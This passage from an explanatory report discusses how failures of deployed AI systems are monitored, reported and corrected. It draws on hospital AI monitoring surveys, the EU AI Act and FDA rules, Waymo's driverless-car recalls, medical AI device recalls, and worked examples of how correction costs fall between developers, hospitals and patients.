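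A gentler option is to give the answer with a warning. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they developed to check software that detects brain bleeds on scans. Five separate models examine each scan, and the radiologist sees how many of them agree with the main one. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, the warnings were worthwhile whenever the main model reported a bleed. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the harm from false alarms often outweighed the benefit of the warnings. The checking tool performed unevenly by gender, age and race, probably because its training data under-represented some patients or differed from the test data. A hospital that relied on it to protect poorly served groups would have to monitor the tool as well.

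### How many hospitals monitor

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 survey of US hospitals. Among those using predictive AI, 79% said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, including 58% that had done so for all or most. Another 18% didn't know. The share that had evaluated all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. Only about half of hospitals responded to the survey, and a "yes" could mean anything from a single check to a permanent programme.

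The experts whom Owens and colleagues interviewed were much less positive. Most of their institutions did only ad hoc monitoring, and the researchers found no example of a well-resourced, structured programme, even at large academic centres. One expert called testing by subgroup the ideal, but "pie in the sky". The interviews were few and the sample wasn't representative, but they probably give a better idea of what monitoring involves than a survey answer.

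Some hospitals do more. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's programme, which checks whether each system is running properly, is still accurate and still benefits clinicians and patients. Each system's plan sets out what to measure, when to review it, and who must respond to a change and how. The response can include switching the system off. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* reports that UW Health, in Wisconsin, holds weekly reviews, and warns that hospitals may treat this work as general IT overhead without asking whether staff have time for it.

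The Institute for Healthcare Improvement notes that the usual measures do not transfer well to AI that writes text, because someone has to judge whether each text is accurate, complete and safe. A hospital using an AI scribe may therefore have to ask clinicians to review a sample of notes.

Hospitals with more money seem more likely to evaluate their AI systems. Nong and colleagues found that local evaluation was more common in hospitals with high operating margins, those in larger health systems and those that had built their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). Some hospitals may not know whom to tell about a fault. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed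 their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024.

### Who must monitor and report

The EU AI Act divides monitoring between developers and deployers of high-risk systems, although these duties won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system as its instructions describe, tell the developer and the authorities about risks and serious incidents, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, which may be far too short to measure performance for a small group. If the hospital with 20,000 patients a year kept its logs for only six months, it would delete most of them long before it had followed 113,000 patients.

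Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan. It doesn't expressly require error rates by group, though a developer may need them to show that the system still meets the Act's other requirements. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), the original Act called for a standard template for these plans, but the amended version requires only guidance from the European Commission. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that medical plans include subgroup analysis and a record of how often doctors override the system. It also recommends that contracts state each party's duties, so a small hospital with little bargaining power could end up doing most of the monitoring.

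The Act exempts sensitive operational data held by police. The developer of a face search system may therefore never learn how many of its matches led to wrongful arrests.

Under Article 73, the developer must also report serious incidents to national authorities. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers deaths and other serious harm, as well as breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A large gap in error rates might count if it amounted to unlawful discrimination. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only those breaches, because separate device rules already require reports of injuries. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025.

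The table compares Article 73 with two American reporting duties already in force.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| FDA device reporting | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | Usually 30 days |
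| FDA device reporting | Hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| US federal crash reporting order | Companies that make or operate automated vehicles | Crashes with the automated system in use within the previous 30 seconds | 5 days for the most serious; monthly for many others |

All three rules concern individual events, so they are a poor way to find unequal error rates. If a test's sensitivity in one group falls from 85% to 75%, each additional missed case may look like an ordinary error. Even a complete set of incident reports wouldn't be enough to calculate an error rate, because it wouldn't include how many people in each group the system had processed.

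The FDA has been considering broader monitoring. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that encouraged developers to plan for monitoring their AI devices after release. That September it asked the public how to measure performance in real use and what should trigger a response when performance declines, but the request created no new duty. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a think-tank report, argues that review before release can't catch unpredictable behaviour that appears only in use, and proposes a low-cost surveillance programme for the devices that need it. Limiting surveillance in this way could save effort on simple devices, but a device that seems predictable on average may still fail a small group.

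Crash reporting works better in one respect, because automated vehicles record a lot of data and the company often learns of a crash immediately. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also publishes many of the reports. The reports show whether a vehicle hit a pedestrian or a cyclist, but they have no standard field for that person's age or skin tone. They also leave out the miles each company's cars have driven and any dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as driverless taxis passing stopped school buses.

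### Who pays for finding the failure

In the earlier triage example, if monitoring raises the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the share of the harm that the developer can expect to pay for rises from 10% to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18%, or from $100,000 to $180,000 of the $1 million total. A developer that cared only about money would have no reason to fund such monitoring.

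The result changes if monitoring also speeds up the repair. Suppose the developer fixes the system after four months, so the total harm is $400,000.

| | Total harm | Developer pays | Others bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Better detection, repair after 10 months | $1,000,000 | $180,000 | $820,000 |
| Better detection, repair after 4 months | $400,000 | $72,000 | $328,000 |

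If the monitoring costs $150,000, it is worthwhile for society because it prevents $600,000 of harm. But the developer would save only $28,000 in compensation. The hospital and its patients would save the other $572,000, and the hospital would recover the cost of monitoring only if its own share were at least about a quarter of that. If patients bear most of the harm, neither organisation has a financial reason to pay for the monitoring.

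A hospital may also prefer not to know its error rates by group. Owens and colleagues point out that institutions are not always liable for harms they say they were unaware of, so a hospital that calculates these rates may be creating evidence against itself. The same records could help a patient prove a claim against the developer. A rule that protected hospitals that monitor and report promptly would weaken the incentive to avoid monitoring, though it should not reduce what an injured patient can recover.

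*From Algorithm to Bedside* observes that fairness audits after release are rarely funded and even more rarely required. Hospitals also worry about the cost. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and a co-author of the paper on its programme, asked in Scientific American whether AI would still be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

Fang and colleagues argue that hospitals can't do this work alone and that regulators should consider requiring developers to make monitoring possible as a condition of use. A developer could spread the cost of one pooled programme across all its customers, probably by charging each a little more. But it would also have an incentive to define error in a way that makes its system look good. Fang and colleagues suggest independent oversight by a body such as the American College of Radiology, as part of accrediting hospitals' imaging departments.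 Hospitals pay fees for that accreditation, so they could still end up paying some of the cost.

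## Recalling or restricting a system that fails

Once someone finds a failure, the developer or deployer has to repair the system, limit its use or switch it off. A *recall* is a formal correction or withdrawal of a defective product already in use. Owners of recalled cars traditionally took them to a garage, but developers can often correct software remotely with an update.

A recall has four steps. First, the developer or a regulator decides that the product has a defect serious enough to need one. The developer then tells the regulator what the defect is, what danger it poses and how many products it affects. Next, the developer supplies a remedy. Finally, someone checks that the remedy worked.

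The driverless taxi company Waymo is the best-documented case. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it filed at least five recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which publishes the filings.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm (a stop sign that folds out from the side of the bus), because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for these buses and then drove on too soon.

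Waymo explains why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, so the car moved off.

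Waymo found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board did not decide on a recall until December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Every car already had the update when Waymo filed the report on 10 December, so the recall changed nothing on the road, but it created a public record against which NHTSA could judge the repair.

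NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo's filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

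### Checking whether the repair worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query is an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA had identified "a large number" of reported incidents, most of which happened after Waymo finished the update.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA counts reported incidents whether or not anyone issued a citation, so the two accounts are consistent. Schools were also closed for the summer during part of that period.

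Most of the incidents came after the update, which may make the repair look worse than it was. The first known incident happened about eight weeks before the update was finished, and the query came roughly 35 school weeks after it. If the weekly number of incidents had stayed the same, about four-fifths would have come after the update. If only slightly more than half did, the weekly number fell by about three-quarters, even though Waymo's fleet was growing. NHTSA's announcement doesn't give the count, so the size of any improvement is unknown. But some cars still drove on after the update, which Waymo had designed to keep them stationary.

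At least one later incident involved a human error that the update would not have prevented. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. To prevent a mistake like this, Waymo would have to change how its assistants work as well as update its cars.

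Showing that a repair worked takes many cases without a failure. If a system handles *n* cases without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Suppose the old software passed one stopped bus in every 1,000 it met. The new software would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that it was any better, and about 30,000 to show that it failed at most a tenth as often. A large taxi fleet can collect that evidence fairly quickly, but a hospital checking a repair for a small group of patients may need years.

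### Freeway construction zones

Waymo had to restrict freeway driving three times in 2026. The first two appear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, the company reviewed six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it made operational changes to help the cars recognise and respond to closures.

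On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and filed a recall of 3,871 systems on 17 June. Its update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed any car that might have entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

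More incidents followed. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the company later counted eight in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

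The California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on all the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department described the cars' repeated entry into construction zones as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban narrowed Waymo's stated scope for California, which had included freeways.

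*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV imposed the ban through Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits. This gave the DMV a stronger position than NHTSA had in the school bus case, where NHTSA has to investigate whether the remedy was inadequate while the cars keep driving. Waymo's cars must stay off California freeways until the company demonstrates that it has corrected the problem.

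Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway driving elsewhere, affecting five of its 13 operating areas in total (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars continued to use ordinary streets. The company still planned to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

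Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had been obeying an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for that recall on 6 November.

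A recall can also begin by limiting where and when a system operates, without new software. In April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down, but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company responded the same day by keeping its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of such flooding. NHTSA accepted this as an interim measure but required Waymo to amend its filing with a full remedy.

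| Recall | Systems or vehicles | First response | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update by 17 November 2025 | NHTSA is investigating incidents after the update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on places and weather | Final remedy in development when filed |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then an update by 29 June | Cars entered closed lanes again in autumn |
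| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips | Final remedy in development |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update by 6 November | Too recent to judge |

### Whether the training data were at fault

Waymo's filings describe what the cars did, but none identifies a gap in the training data. Waymo left the standard form's field for the cause of the defect blank in its school bus, flood and construction filings. Elsewhere in the school bus filing, it attributes the fault to a software change and a feature meant to help buses, which looks more like a design fault than an out-of-distribution failure.

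Construction zones are a better candidate for a failure outside the training distribution. Their layout changes from site to site and sometimes overnight, so some arrangements of cones and signs are probably rare in any training data. But Waymo says the car may have failed to recognise the zone or may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. Training on more construction zones might fix the first problem but not the second. In the flood case, the car detected the water, so at least part of the problem was its response. Only Waymo has the data to settle these questions.

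### What Waymo paid and what others risked

Waymo had to find the faults, write and test the updates, and deal with several investigations. It also lost freeway trips and received at least 12 citations. The filings don't include the cost of any of this. Installing the updates was probably cheap, because Waymo owns every affected car and had no customers or dealers to notify.

Schoolchildren had to cross in front of cars that might move off, and cars drove at speed through places where road workers might be standing. Neither group had agreed to take part. Police officers had to deal with cars that interfered with their work. Austin's school district also spent staff time documenting violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading, according to The Robot Report. The 12 January incident happened at 7:55 a.m. while children were boarding, so Waymo was still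 driving there at those times.

No injuries are known from the school bus or construction incidents. In a separate case in January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, and the company reported minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough so close to the school at drop-off time.

A child who was endangered but unhurt generally has no claim for damages, so *c*, the fraction of the loss that victims can recover, is zero for most of these incidents. The freeway ban cost Waymo money even though nobody could have sued. A regulator can put pressure on a developer when liability law does not. But the cost of a ban depends on how much business the developer loses, which may have little to do with how much danger its system caused.

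These failures were also unusually visible because they were filmed, whereas a patient whose scan was misread has no comparable recording. Buses in Austin carry cameras that film cars passing their stop arms, and video of the car trying to pass the highway patrol spread on social media.

### Recalls of medical AI

A medical device manufacturer must notify the FDA within 10 working days when it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health. The FDA's recall database is therefore the main public record of failures that led to a correction.

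Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, followed by a delay or loss of function. Many of the recalled devices had come to market without clinical validation, which suggests that better testing might have caught some faults earlier.

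Siontis and colleagues' study of 903 devices, which found little published information broken down by age and sex, counted 43 recalled devices, just under 5%. Lin and colleagues had found 40 recalled devices among 691. All three studies drew on the FDA's list of AI devices, so they overlap heavily and their similar figures are not independent results.

These counts don't measure how often distribution shift causes failures. A recall can follow a software crash, a wrongly labelled image or a mechanical fault in a scanner that happens to contain AI. Even a diagnostic error may come from a programming mistake that affects every patient equally. To count out-of-distribution failures, researchers would need the cause of each fault and the error rates by group, but public recall notices seldom include both.

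Recall counts also depend on how hard anyone looks for faults. Suppose one company finds eight of the 10 faults in its devices, while another finds four of 20. If each discovery leads to a recall, the second company will have half as many recalls despite having twice as many faults. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recall events. These companies could have released products too early, but they may also have more devices in use and more staff to investigate complaints.

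A high error rate in one group is particularly likely to be missing from the count, because each missed case can look like an ordinary mistake. The developer may also improve the model for that group in a routine update. The FDA distinguishes a recall from an enhancement to a device that was not defective, so the change might never appear in the recall database.

### Corrective action under the EU AI Act

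Under the AI Act, recalling a system can mean returning it to the developer, taking it out of service or disabling it. Article 20 requires the developer of a high-risk system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately if the developer has reason to think it breaks the Act's rules. The developer must also inform the system's distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must investigate the cause and notify the authorities.

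Article 79 lets national authorities act when the developer has not. An authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents such a risk must evaluate it, paying particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

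Article 20 applies only if the developer has reason to think the system breaks a rule, so a high error rate for one group does not automatically trigger it. A developer that has never measured errors by group may not have such a reason. Under Article 82, authorities can require action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, but they would need evidence of that risk, which also depends on monitoring. Article 20 is also among the postponed rules for high-risk systems.

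### Systems that no recall duty reaches

Recall duties come from laws on particular products, so they don't apply to much of the software discussed earlier. The table shows the main rules that could require a correction.

| System | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Vehicle recall law | Vehicle law |
| Tumour detector sold as a medical device | FDA recall rules | Medical device law, with Article 20 later |
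| Sepsis alert built into hospital records software | Often no FDA recall duty | Usually medical device law |
| Software that scores job interviews, or police face searches | No federal recall duty | Article 20 from December 2027 |
| Ordinary dictation software | No federal recall duty | None under the AI Act |
| Openly published weather model | No federal recall duty | Generally none under the AI Act |

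A customer can still complain or cancel a contract, and a regulator can sometimes act under another law, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it banned Rite Aid from using face recognition. But if a company finds that the latest version of its dictation service is much less accurate for speakers with one accent, it generally doesn't have to tell anyone.

Even where a duty exists, the developer may be unable to install the remedy. Waymo knows which software each of its cars runs and can change it directly. Cognitec had updated its face recognition software several times, but British police were still using a version from 2020. Requiring Cognitec to offer an update would not have helped the people the old version falsely matched unless the Home Office had also been required to install it.

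Downloaded models are harder still to correct. OpenAI can publish a better version of Whisper, but it can't find or disable the copies people have already downloaded. The maker of a medical transcription tool could replace the model in its own product, so a recall duty would be more useful if it applied to that company. A developer could also ask commercial users to register for safety notices, although people who ignored the model card's warning about high-risk uses might not register either.

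### When withdrawal does more harm

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said they have "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians, and the company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes. These averages don't excuse a specific fault near school buses, but they matter in deciding how to respond. If the figures are even roughly right, taking every Waymo off the road would probably increase injuries, because many passengers would switch to cars driven by humans.

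A narrower restriction avoids much of that loss. California banned only freeway driving, where the repeated construction incidents had occurred. Austin's request covered only the hours when buses were loading. That seems a modest sacrifice to protect children, although five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January. The filings don't give the rates at which Waymos and human drivers pass stopped buses, so we can't tell from them whether the restriction would make children safer.

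Suppose a cancer detector helps doctors find 30 extra cancers a year in patients under 80 but misleads them into missing five more in patients over 80. Withdrawing it would prevent those five missed diagnoses but cause 30 others. Switching it off only for patients over 80 would prevent the five without causing the 30. A developer can't reliably switch off a dictation service for only one accent, so it may have to warn every user or return to an earlier version.

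Returning to an earlier version can be the fastest remedy when an update caused the fault. It might have stopped Waymo's school bus problem, which appeared only after the August release, but it would also have removed any safety improvements in that release. Switching a system off suddenly is also risky. For example, nurses who have relied on an alert for two years may need time and extra staff to replace it.

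### Correction time and the developer's share

In the earlier triage example, the system does $100,000 of harm a month for 10 months, and the developer pays 10% of it. Halving the correction time to five months halves the total harm, but the developer still pays 10%. That percentage changes only if detection, attribution or recovery changes.

Suppose monitoring raises the chance of detection to 0.9 and a clear declaration of scope raises the chance of attribution to 0.8. If victims can still recover half their losses, the developer's share of the losses becomes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%.

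| | Total harm | Developer pays | Others bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Correction in five months | $500,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Better detection and attribution | $1,000,000 | $360,000 | $640,000 |
| All three changes | $500,000 | $180,000 | $320,000 |

Faster correction alone saves patients and hospitals $450,000, more than the $260,000 they save from better detection and attribution. It also prevents some injuries, which compensation can't do.

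The larger share gives the developer a reason to act faster. Suppose an emergency repair that halves the correction time costs $100,000. With a 10% share, the developer would save only $50,000 in compensation and would have no financial reason to hurry. With a 36% share, it would save $180,000.

Faster correction can reduce a developer's incentive to prevent the failure. The training data that would have prevented all the harm cost $300,000. If the developer bears 36% of the harm and correction takes 10 months, it would buy the data to avoid paying $360,000. If it can repair the system in five months, it expects to pay only $180,000, plus $100,000 for the emergency repair. It would then save $20,000 by releasing the system without the data and repairing it later, while patients and hospitals would bear $320,000 of the harm.
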